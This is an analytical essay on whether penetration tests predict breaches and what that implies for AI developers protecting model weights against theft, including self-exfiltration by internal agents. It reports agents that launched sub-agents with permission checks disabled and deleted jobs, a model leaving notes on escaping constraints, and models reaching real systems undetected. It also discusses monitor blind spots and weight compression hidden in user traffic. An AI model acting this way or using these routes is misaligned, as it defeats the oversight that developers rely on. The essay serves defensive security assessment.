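Financial regulators have made testing part of supervision. In Britain's CBEST programme, testers attack a financial firm's live corporate systems. Specialists first identify which attackers could plausibly do severe damage to the firm's important services, and the testers imitate them. In 2025 these attackers included hostile states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most common scenarios involved compromised suppliers, deception of staff and insiders.

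The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, a joint report with the two other British financial regulators, summarises 13 assessments. Testers exploited weak or badly stored passwords, excessive permissions and poor separation between parts of a network. Some firms' monitoring was poorly tuned. The weakness most directly relevant to weight theft was a limited ability to detect data leaving the network.

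The report counts 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. A tactic is a step such as obtaining a password or gaining higher privileges, so one intrusion may involve dozens. The summary doesn't give the number of failed attempts or the number of assessments in which the team reached its final goal.

The same report shows why regulators don't rely on questionnaires alone. Firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers), and on average their scores exceeded their targets in every area, with day-to-day intelligence operations rated highest. A reader who saw only these ratings would have had little reason to worry, but the tests found weak detection at some of these firms. The ratings and the tests measured different things, and a firm can understand its attackers well and still fail to notice one.

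The European Union has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. One aim of the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is to help firms meet the testing requirements of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. These tests used to be voluntary, as an official recalled in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), financial firms that authorities select must now be tested at least every three years. The ECB is the test authority for the largest banks.

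The ECB's guidance on test summary reports, *TIBER-EU* (2025), asks for most of the facts that are missing from public accounts. A report must include the attack paths the team used, which targets it did and did not capture, any detections by the defenders, and any help the organisers gave the testers. It must also analyse why attacks succeeded and outline a plan for repairs. The record of help is especially valuable because a team given a password hasn't shown how hard it would be to steal one.

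Regulators therefore know far more than the public does. Linklaters' *UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) notes that before 2023 only participating firms saw the results. The public now gets a yearly summary that combines the firms' results without naming them. The summary suits the aim of helping firms improve, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the firms with the worst results later suffered the worst breaches.

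### Why validation is scarce

Regulators might be able to carry out that check. DORA requires financial institutions to undergo tests and to report major technology incidents. Majewski (2026), in *DORA Review*, reports that the first annual review covered 3,383 incidents. Such incidents include more than break-ins, so regulators would first have to pick out the relevant cases. They could then compare each tested firm's results with its later record.

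Even with that data, the comparison would be difficult, partly because testers succeed so often that their success does little to distinguish vulnerable organisations from safe ones. Suppose that testers get into 95 out of 100 organisations, and that criminals breach five of the 100 during the following year. Even if all five were among the 95, knowing that testers had got into an organisation would raise its estimated risk of a breach only from 5% to 5.3%. A finer measure, such as how long the testers took or whether the defenders noticed, might predict breaches better.

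Breaches are also rare, so a study would have to be large. Suppose that organisations with good test results have a 2% chance of a breach each year, and those with bad results have a 4% chance. A study would need to follow about 1,100 organisations in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 143 assessments a year, CISA would take more than 15 years to assess about 2,200 organisations.

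An accurate and useful test can look like a false alarm in the data if the organisation fixes what the testers found and then avoids a breach. The same can happen if an organisation with poor monitoring does badly in a test and then reports no breach because it hasn't noticed one.

The evidence is clearer when organisations don't fix the flaws that tests find. GAO described a weapon programme that had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. The earlier tests had correctly predicted how a later attacker could succeed. But the later attackers were also testers, who may have read the earlier reports, so these cases are only modest evidence that tests predict what criminals would do.

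Insurers and companies that sell security ratings are better placed to study how well assessments predict breaches, since they cover many more organisations. An insurer can compare answers on its application forms with later claims, and a rating company can compare its scores with later breaches. A strong correlation would support using those forms and scores but would not validate penetration tests, because neither method involves trying to break in. Ratings also depend largely on what is visible from the internet, which should not include a developer's weight storage.

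Known breaches resemble the tests. In the 2014 attack on the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the American government's staff records, intruders logged in with a contractor's credentials. According to GAO, they stayed in the networks for at least 14 months and took background information on 21 million people. Testers, too, repeatedly report the use of valid accounts, slow detection and unnoticed exfiltration. Tests therefore seem to be a good guide to how organisations are breached, but nobody has shown how well they predict which organisations will be breached, or when.

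### Breaches after an assessment

Breaches that follow a clean penetration test are hard to document, because a company that has just lost its data has little reason to publish the test it passed. Breaches that follow other kinds of assessment are easier to find. METR's SOC 2 certificate, for example, did not prevent a thief from taking an API key from a server outside METR's infrastructure.

In one case, a security assessment created the weakness that later testers used. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), from the American water industry's security information centre, explains how CISA's team first got into the infrastructure organisation whose domain it took over. The team used a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a server remotely, which an outside company had left behind after an earlier assessment. Whatever that assessment had concluded, the network was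 no longer safe after it. CISA's team had permission to break in, but a criminal could have found the same program.

The 2013 theft of customer data from the American retailer Target shows how a test's scope could matter. GAO reports that Target's payment system had no direct connection to the internet. The attackers entered through a refrigeration contractor, reached the payment system across a shared network, and took the details of 41 million customers. A team that attacked the payment system only from the internet could have failed repeatedly without learning anything about that route.

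Tests also tend not to reproduce long intrusions. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 notes that the attackers who exploited the software company SolarWinds used novel techniques, erased signs of their presence and kept their access to commercial networks for months, whereas a typical military exercise lasts one or two weeks. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 had warned that tests without realistic attackers could leave defenders with a "false sense of confidence". The office's programme also includes long-running operations, in which red teams stay on networks between exercises, and it ran six of these in fiscal 2025.

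### What carries over to AI developers

The results from inside a network are the most useful to an AI developer. Military red teams that got past the outer defences were generally successful, and CISA's teams moved widely through organisations that had invested in security. These results roughly match the estimates of RAND's experts, who gave criminal groups more than an 80% chance of expanding their access at an average company. Someone estimating the risk at a developer should start by expecting an assumed-breach team to spread through the network, and a few failed tests should not change that expectation much. Evidence that the developer had isolated its weights as thoroughly as the two military headquarters should change it more.

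The finding of slow detection probably applies to AI developers as well. Testers mostly found ordinary causes, such as unread logs, constant alarms and teams that didn't talk to each other, and there is no obvious reason AI developers would avoid these. Anthropic, for instance, depends on other models to keep a rare serious alarm from getting lost among the thousands of flags its monitoring raises each week.

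In 2022 and 2023, the Pentagon was moving classified data to commercial clouds but could not independently test the parts that providers treated as proprietary. DOT&E noted that newer contracts and legislation required such tests. Anthropic runs its main models on clouds owned by some of the same companies. Unless its contracts allow testers to attack the providers' systems, even a thorough test of Anthropic's own network would leave out part of the path to the weights.

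Tests in these sectors provide strong evidence about an attacker's chance of reaching valuable systems, but very little about the last step of a theft, which is removing something as large as a model's weights. Military testers often aim to disrupt a mission, which they can do without taking any data. Bank testers may succeed by reaching a payment system or a customer database. The 100 gigabytes that one of GAO's teams copied would be only a small part of a multi-terabyte set of weights.

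A developer can also restrict access more tightly than a bank or an army can, because few people at an AI company need to copy the weights, while thousands of bank employees need customer records to do their jobs. This should make the weights easier to defend if the developer does restrict access, although the machines that serve the model still have to read the weights all day.

There are too few AI developers for a statistical study of whether penetration tests predict breaches, which other sectors have not yet managed either. If five developers each commissioned one test a year and published every result, they would need about 440 years to supply the roughly 2,200 cases in the earlier example. Developers will have to rely on measurements taken within each test, such as how far the team got and when the defenders noticed, because they will not have breach statistics for their own industry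 in time.

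## How does a model inside a lab differ from a human attacker?

Penetration tests measure what people can do. A model working as an agent inside a developer's network starts closer to the weights than most hired testers, can run as many copies at once, and may be better at breaking into computers. But it is easier to monitor and has no outside help. The transfer condition requires the testers to have had at least the options, access and effort available to the model, and an ordinary test doesn't meet it. A test comes much closer if the team starts with an agent's permissions and can use the model.

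### Which routes are open to a model?

RAND wrote its nine categories of attack with human attackers in mind. The table applies them to an outsider, an employee and an agent doing internal work. The entries are rough judgements because the access developers give agents varies widely.

| Category of attack | Outside attacker | Human insider | Model as internal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Needs a flaw or a deceived employee | Possible, within the limits on staff devices | Runs code all day for its work, usually in a sandbox |
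| Abusing credentials | Must steal them first | Has some already | Has those its tasks require and may come across others |
| Undermining the access control system | Only after breaking in | Open to the few who administer it | Mostly indirect, through code it writes |
| Bypassing access control | Open | Open, with better knowledge of the system | Open, with similar knowledge if it can read the code |
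| Attacks specific to AI | Mostly through the public service | Through research tools | Through research tools and training data |
| Isolated networks and eavesdropping | Hard | Can carry equipment in | Only through software on machines it can already use |
| Physical access | Break-in or disguise | Has a pass | Closed without a person's help |
| Suppliers | Open | Open | Software only |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, threats, planted staff | Personal contacts | Persuasion in writing |

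An agent inside a lab is usually better placed than a human outsider to break into computers and attack AI systems, but worse placed than a human outsider or insider to do anything that requires a body, money or face-to-face contact. A team that enters a building or bribes a technician is therefore using options that a model working alone doesn't have, while a team that starts outside the network may spend weeks getting access that an agent has on its first day.

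According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Claude Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. But it could attempt most of the harmful actions Anthropic assessed, so the company could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of them, including self-exfiltration.

Anthropic sorts attacks on its weights into six main categories: compromised staff devices, suppliers, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, gaining higher privileges, and moving data out. No category is specifically about an agent misusing access that staff deliberately gave it. Some of the company's ten controls should still hinder an agent. An egress limit slows a large transfer no matter who starts it, and a second employee can refuse an agent's request for the weights as easily as a colleague's. Other controls, such as hardware keys and approved laptops, probably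 do much less. They keep strangers from logging in, but an agent may be working in a session that an employee has already opened.

### Access given for work

A model runs on the machines that hold its weights, but the code it writes normally runs on other machines. To steal the weights, an agent would therefore have to get from those machines to one that stores or processes the weights, as a human intruder would.

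The access an agent gets for its work is a bigger advantage. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement, and occasionally gave it "relatively sensitive internal access". An employee doing the same jobs would have gone through a hiring process and would be one person working limited hours.

The August 2026 risk report describes an unmonitored agent with considerable access. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company learned of the agents from the deletion, not from its monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent meant to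 delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

The ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines by their persistent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. An agent that helps run a training cluster has this kind of access for as long as its task lasts, so ASL-3 seems not to cover an attacker in that position.

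This is an inference from the definition. Anthropic has not said that the exclusion applies to models, and it probably had people in mind when it wrote "insiders". The inference also doesn't cover agents confined to a sandbox with no route to the cluster, since they have no such access. But whether or not software can be an insider, if Anthropic doesn't claim that its security would stop a researcher with a certain login, it has given no reason to think that the same security would stop an agent using that login. Any extra reassurance about the agent has to come from defences that apply only to models, such as monitoring their reasoning.

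Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. This change removed a researcher acting alone from the standard's scope.

### Code, speed and copies

A human intruder usually has to find a flaw in the developer's software, whereas a model may be writing that software. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A model could in principle add a weakness for itself or a later model to use. Anthropic treats such backdoors as a separate danger. People review changes to its shared code before they take effect, and another Claude model checks proposed changes for obvious vulnerabilities.

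Human review has become less thorough as models have improved. Anthropic said in February that most staff automatically approved code changes and simple commands. When people had to approve a command, they appeared easy to mislead, probably because almost nothing they reviewed was malicious. A penetration test rarely measures this risk, because few developers would let hired testers plant real flaws in software the company uses.

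Five testers working for a month put in about 800 hours, which 100 copies of a model could match in one eight-hour day. An hour of a model's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a tester's, and copies tend to overlook the same things. Even so, a developer that justifies a one-month test by saying that attackers rarely spend longer is relying on how human attackers behave, which may not apply to a model.

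Copies also have a difficulty that a human team doesn't. Five people can agree on a moment to act, but copies in separate sessions can't easily decide that one of them should attack and the rest should wait. Anthropic uses this to argue that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving its monitors several chances. Suppose that a model has n good opportunities and takes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is

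np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is highest when p = 1/n. When n is large, that maximum is only about 37%. The remaining 63% is made up of a 37% chance that the model never attacks and a 26% chance that it attacks at least twice.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Anthropic draws. When the model attacks at all, it attacks again only 42% of the time (26 out of 63), and a model that attacked less often would be even more likely to stop at one. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to choose its rate of attack so precisely, which is reasonable. A model that attacked three times on average would follow a first attack with a second about 84% of the time. But a model that steals its weights on the first attempt doesn't need a second, so the argument is more reassuring about harms that take many actions than about weight theft.

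### What a model lacks

Human attackers can plan in private, but a developer can record both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic has other models read much of this material. No penetration tester is watched this closely, so even if a team of testers goes unnoticed, a model may find it harder to do the same.

Records of a model's actions are useful only if somebody acts on them. Anthropic found two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted many jobs on a cluster. The first stage of monitoring had flagged both, but the later stages, which determine what researchers see, passed on neither. Those stages look mainly for the most dangerous behaviour, so they might have passed on an attempted theft. Most of this monitoring also happens after the model has acted, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsuitable for irreversible harms. Weight theft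 is irreversible unless the transfer is slow enough for someone to interrupt it.

A model can't walk into a data centre, and by default it has no money or accomplice. A person who helped it could provide money and physical access. Transformer describes a malicious employee who hijacks a well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government. Together they would have the employee's pass and contacts as well as the model's speed, so tests of people alone or models alone could underestimate what they could do.

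Models also lack continuous memory. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so a longer plan has to be stored in summaries, files or messages. Anthropic regards this as a safeguard because staff or monitors can read these channels. It thinks somebody would probably discover a plan that spread to hundreds of sessions over a few days. But written notes can partly replace memory. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model deployed inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Somebody evidently found these notes, since they became public, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument, but it is unknown how many similar notes have gone unread.

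A human thief can succeed by handing the stolen weights to a buyer. To keep running after an escape, a model needs computing power outside the lab. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an escaped Claude Opus 4.6 would shut down for lack of money or because of technical errors, though the weights would already have left the lab by then.

### A person and models against the same monitor

Few exercises compare a person with models on the same defence. The best public example is the three weeks that David Rein, a METR staff member, spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems and information, and staff to answer his questions. He produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks, which Anthropic then used to measure two versions of a monitor.

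| Attacks from the exercise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Rein's medium-effort attacks: strategies that largely failed to get past the monitor | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Rein's best strategy: share of attacks flagged | About 0% | About 0% |
| Model-written attacks, grouped by how much the model knew about that strategy | 14 of 15 stopped | 14 of 15 stopped |

Rein was a much stronger opponent than the models. If he had found no way past the monitor, that would have been good evidence that those models would fail too. He did find one, so his result shows only that someone with his skill and information could beat the monitor.

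80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the wider exercise similarly. Rein found overly broad permissions, unmonitored jobs, and monitors that were trivial to fool, but the models were "comically bad" at key parts of an attack. METR judged that none of the new vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, none was as serious as the weaknesses it already knew about, which suggests that it understood its own weaknesses well but that its monitoring had worse flaws than the ones Rein found.

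Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses because the model lacked information about them. When asked to guess the most important weaknesses, it did not mention them. Anthropic admits that this defence relies to a significant extent on "security by obscurity" and would work less well if an adversary had used the training data to teach the model about the weaknesses. A model that can read internal documents might also learn about them while working.

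The exercise dates from February and March 2026, and models have become more capable since then. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best public models and that it did not plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Hired testers who use the best public model may therefore be working with a weaker model than the one whose behaviour they are supposed to predict.

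METR used Rein's exercise in its study of whether agents at four developers could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and a motive to start a small one. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly" and adds that the agents had the opportunity. A rogue deployment can run on the developer's own machines, so the ability to start one does not show that an agent could reach the weights or move several terabytes out of the network.

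### Anthropic's assessments of self-exfiltration

In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed five reasons to expect that self-exfiltration would not lead to a catastrophe and graded the strength of each. It graded most of them again in its April report on Mythos Preview.

| Reason | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Weak |
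| Limited harm even if it succeeds | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security on the weights | Weak | Weak, combined with other measures that block actions |
| The model could hardly support itself outside | Weak | Not graded separately |

Anthropic seems to have lowered the grade for monitoring because it expected the new model to make fewer mistakes, not because the monitors had become worse. In February, it thought it very likely that a model planning to steal its weights would make this obvious in its written reasoning, and it expected such a model to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. By April, Anthropic thought it only likely that the model would reveal its plan, and said that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". Its confidence that monitoring would detect a failed attempt had risen from more likely than not to likely.

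Both reports give much weight to the model's motives and relatively little to the security of the weights. That may be right for these models, but penetration tests can't check a judgement about motives. Several grades also depend on the assumption that the model is not good at acting covertly. If that is wrong, more than one safeguard would be weaker than its grade suggests.

The February report also listed findings that would cast doubt on its claims, including the claim that ordinary security measures make it difficult to exfiltrate weights. Anthropic would doubt this claim if a model not substantially more capable than Opus 4.6 proved able to exfiltrate weights, or other data of similar size under similar protection. It would also do so if it found more weaknesses in its controls that made undetected exfiltration seem more feasible.

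A successful test with decoy weights would produce almost exactly the first finding, so Anthropic deserves credit for describing an experiment that could refute its own claim. However, the report doesn't describe a result that would support the claim, or mention anyone trying the experiment. If nobody has, the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for the claim. The April report replaced the list with a general statement that Anthropic would probably repeat its analysis for new training runs that could change the risk, which gives outsiders less to check.

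In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to low. Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating anyway was sensible given evidence not predicted by those arguments.

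Anthropic's monitors read the same shares of internal traffic in August as in April, although one of them now ran on a newer model. According to the commentary, the incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in a category of traffic where one monitor reads about one exchange in 500. If an attack were spread over 100 such exchanges, that monitor would have an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

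The August report's main argument about self-exfiltration is that Anthropic would detect it and then limit the damage. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would detect it, because of three earlier incidents in which, according to Anthropic, Claude models reached real systems through a misconfigured outside test environment. Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found the incidents in a review it began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

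The example is a good one, but it mainly shows gaps in the monitoring's coverage, not that the monitors fail where they are running. Anthropic had already said in April that its main monitoring did not cover most evaluations. The incidents show that Anthropic can hold a record of serious misconduct for months without knowing it, and an agent's chance of stealing weights depends partly on how many such gaps exist.

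thezvi also rejects the claim that Anthropic could limit the harm after an escape. He sees no reason to presume that the escape of Model 2 would be anything but quite bad, and suspects that the argument depends on a very high threshold for what counts as harm. His objection applies to the grade of "moderate" for limited harm as well. In February and April, Anthropic argued that catching a model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful theft would increase it. That comparison becomes less favourable as models improve, because a more capable model would evade detection more often, succeed more often, and do more harm outside.

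Another of his objections concerns Anthropic's list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. He thinks the company's answers to those eight threats are evidence about unlisted ones only if it had not prepared for the eight in particular. Penetration tests have the same weakness. If a developer knows which routes the testers will try and closes them beforehand, the testers' failure provides little evidence about other routes.

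### When a human result sets a limit for a model

If the transfer condition holds, a model that tries to get the weights out is at most as likely to succeed as the testers, so any upper limit on the testers' chance of success also applies to the model. If instead the testers had no option, access or effort that the model lacks, the model is at least as likely to succeed as they are, so any lower limit on the testers' chance also applies to the model. If each has something the other lacks, neither conclusion follows.

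To get an upper limit on the model's chance of success, suppose that testers start with an agent's account, the source code, at least as much time as a real attack would have, and as many copies of the developer's best internal model as a real attack could involve. They can do whatever the model could do alone, and can add their own ideas. If ten independent teams like this all failed, the 95% upper limit on their chance of success would be 26%, and that limit would also apply to the model. This assumes that the copies do their best for the testers. If the model held back during the test but not in a real attack, the testers would have lacked its full ability, and the limit might not apply to it.

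If a tester with only an agent's tools and permissions gets a decoy file out in a day, using well-known techniques that the model has already mastered, the model would probably succeed at least as often if it tried. The tester's success rate is then a likely lower limit on the model's. Rein's best strategy against the monitor did not set such a limit for the models of early 2026, because they were much less skilled than he was. It would set one for a later model that had the same access and matched his skill.

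Many penetration tests put no upper limit on the chance that a model could steal its own weights. A team might imitate a criminal gang, spend a month on deceptive emails and the company's public websites, and never get inside. The developer would learn something useful about the threat from criminals. But an internal agent faces none of the obstacles that stopped the team, so even repeating the test 59 times would not show that the agent is likely to fail.

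In practice, the testers and the model often share some routes but not others. Suppose that the testers try the shared routes at least as well as the model could, and let q be the model's chance of succeeding by a route that was closed to them. The model's total chance can't exceed the sum of the two:

p(model) ≤ p(team) + q.

After 59 failures, the upper limit on the first term is 5%. If the developer can say only that q is below 30% (an invented figure), the limit on the model's chance of success is 35%. Another 240 failures would reduce it only to 31%. The developer would learn more by giving the testers one of the missing options, such as the ability to submit code to a realistic copy of its systems, because the tests would then measure part of the risk that the developer had been guessing at.

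## How much protection does the size of the weights give?

Of all the steps in stealing weights, sending them out of the network is the one where a person and a model face the most similar obstacles. A connection limited to ten megabits per second carries no more for a model than for a person, so testers' measurements of this step should also hold for a model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, state the principle behind such limits: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

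### Hours or weeks

An egress limit caps the rate at which data may leave, and the time a thief needs is the file size divided by that rate. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The sizes and rates in the table are illustrative.

| Rate | 2 terabytes | A file a tenth of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
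| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* (May 2025) described the company's limits as preliminary. The company aimed to make them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected.

A limit on outgoing traffic gives less protection if it applies to each machine rather than to the whole site. *SNAS* (2026), a design for controlling the outgoing traffic of sandboxed programs, lets operators set a limit for each computing node. That keeps one program from using up the network, but if 1,000 machines could each send 10 megabits per second and the site had no overall limit, together they could send two terabytes in 27 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives a similar example, in which 10,000 servers each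 leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, too fast for people to stop the theft.

### The traffic that has to leave

Inference servers have to send data to customers, so a developer can't cap uploads below what those customers need. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) cites Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes of plain text a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could send two terabytes in just over three days.

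Greenblatt nevertheless thought that the total output of a developer's best model might be about as large as its weights. He reasoned that a company generating far more text than that would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to defeat a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. Forcing thieves to defeat physical security would be especially valuable against a model acting alone, because it can't carry a drive out of a building.

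Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on how far a developer can compress the text its model produces. He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for everyone on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. The books would take up 10 terabytes at a tenth of a bit per token, but as much space as the weights at one bit per token. An early experiment got below one bit per token, but Greenblatt thought the same method was unlikely to reach a tenth of a bit without further measures. He later found the approach somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models, though he noted that users typically don't need to receive the long reasoning these models produce.

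Rinberg and colleagues have since used a language model to compress text further. They reduced chat responses to 18% of their original size, and to 9% after tuning the model to the topic. On competition mathematics problems, they reached 3% to 4% by asking a model to rewrite its answers briefly before compressing them.

They also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which the strong model answers only ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. On harder benchmarks, this let the weaker model solve 7% to 38% of the problems that it had previously failed but the strong model could solve. A developer could set an extremely low cap this way, but its customers would lose most of the strong model's advantage on difficult work.

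The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs, and it requires other controls where they aren't. It suggests removing a model's reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area, and putting data-heavy systems inside that area.

### Smaller, worse copies

A thief can also compress the weights. If the developer compresses its outgoing text tenfold and lowers the cap on outgoing data to match, a thief who compresses the weights tenfold can still transfer them in the original time.

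*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examined how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Developers already compress models, but the compressed version has to run quickly, so ordinary methods can shrink a model only about fourfold while keeping it close to the original. A thief can accept a copy that needs repair later. The researchers therefore compressed two small open models much more severely, then trained them further to recover some of the lost quality. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

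| Model | Reduction in size | MMLU score before | After compression and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The study's main result is in the second row, which it describes as 16-fold compression. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points, and the repair used about 0.01% as much text as its original training. But even at a milder 11-fold compression, the larger model lost about half of its advantage over random guessing, perhaps partly because the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The multiple-choice score also doesn't reflect all of the damage to the smaller model. Its error in predicting ordinary text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it was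 about 50% more uncertain about each next token.

The researchers suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by as much as 160 times for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This figure is much weaker evidence, because it is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers did not test whether the compressed model still worked well.

Compression may also save less at a frontier developer, because the sizes in the table are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each, and companies often run models at 8 or even 4 bits. If the thief found a 4-bit copy on the server, the table's 14-fold compression would make that copy only about 3.5 times smaller.

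### From months to days

The study then estimated how long it would take to steal a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 3.6 terabytes of weights. It assumes that the thief already controls the server but can't remove a drive, and that the defenders inspect outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the stolen data in ordinary responses to users' accounts. The table assumes that the thief controls 0.2% of the daily users and that hidden data makes up a tenth of what those users receive, which are the values most favourable to the thief within the study's ranges.

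| What an average user receives each day | Full-size weights | 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters more than compression. Adding one image a day shortens the theft by a factor of about 50, compared with 32 for compression. A developer could therefore gain a lot of protection by generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need to send out only text. The researchers call 32-fold compression extreme but report that a model keeps some of its performance at that level. Their MMLU tests stopped slightly short of 32-fold, and the strongest compression they tested already removed about a quarter of the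 smaller model's advantage over guessing.

To estimate the chance of success, the study assumes that defenders have a fixed 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. At that rate, a theft that takes four months would succeed 89% of the time, and compressing the weights would raise this only to 99.6%. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, the thief would succeed about 0.2% of the time with the full-size weights and 83% of the time with the compressed ones. Compression therefore helps a thief most when defenders are fairly good at detecting theft, and a test of detection would show whether they are.

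The model leaves out two things that could help the defenders. A more active thief might be easier to notice, and compressing the weights takes computing power on the servers the thief has broken into.

The researchers also tested three defences:

- Training a model to be harder to compress increased the thief's costs by 3–10%, which is little help against someone who can make the file ten times smaller.
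- Repeatedly changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour should prevent pieces stolen at different times from fitting together. The researchers could cheaply undo this for one layer of a small model, though recovering the whole model was much harder.
- A watermark in the weights can record when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

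They considered the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and fairly robust. It could help a developer prove that a copy was stolen and find the leak, and the prospect of prosecution might deter a human thief. But it works only after the weights have been stolen, so it offers much less protection against self-exfiltration.

### Checking that responses are genuine

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit how much data a thief can hide in a model's responses. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using randomness generated from a number called a seed. If the developer records the prompt, the response and the seed, a second computer with the same model can check whether the model would have chosen those tokens. Rounding differences between machines leave the check uncertain for only around 2% of tokens. Changing any of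 the others risks being flagged, so a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide little data.

The researchers estimated the most hidden data a thief could send by counting how many different tokens the checker would accept at each position. If it accepts only one, the thief can send nothing there, and if it accepts two, at most one bit. They tested four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For the largest model, hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. With a terabyte of weights and a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

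This is a worst-case limit, and the researchers expect real leakage to be lower. However, the 200-fold slowdown assumes a thief who could otherwise use the entire channel. The compression study already assumed that hidden data could fill at most a tenth of the channel, so verification would slow the thief in that study by a factor of much less than 200.

The rate of false alarms is unclear, because the paper's summary gives it as below 1% and its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. A billion tokens a day would produce up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second, so a developer would need to combine evidence from many tokens before investigating anyone.

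Checking a response takes less computing time than writing it because the computer can process all the tokens at once. The researchers estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The developer also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of responses carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The main burden may be organisational, since the method requires a separate verification server that the thief hasn't compromised, complete and unaltered logs, and a random selection process that the thief can't predict or influence.

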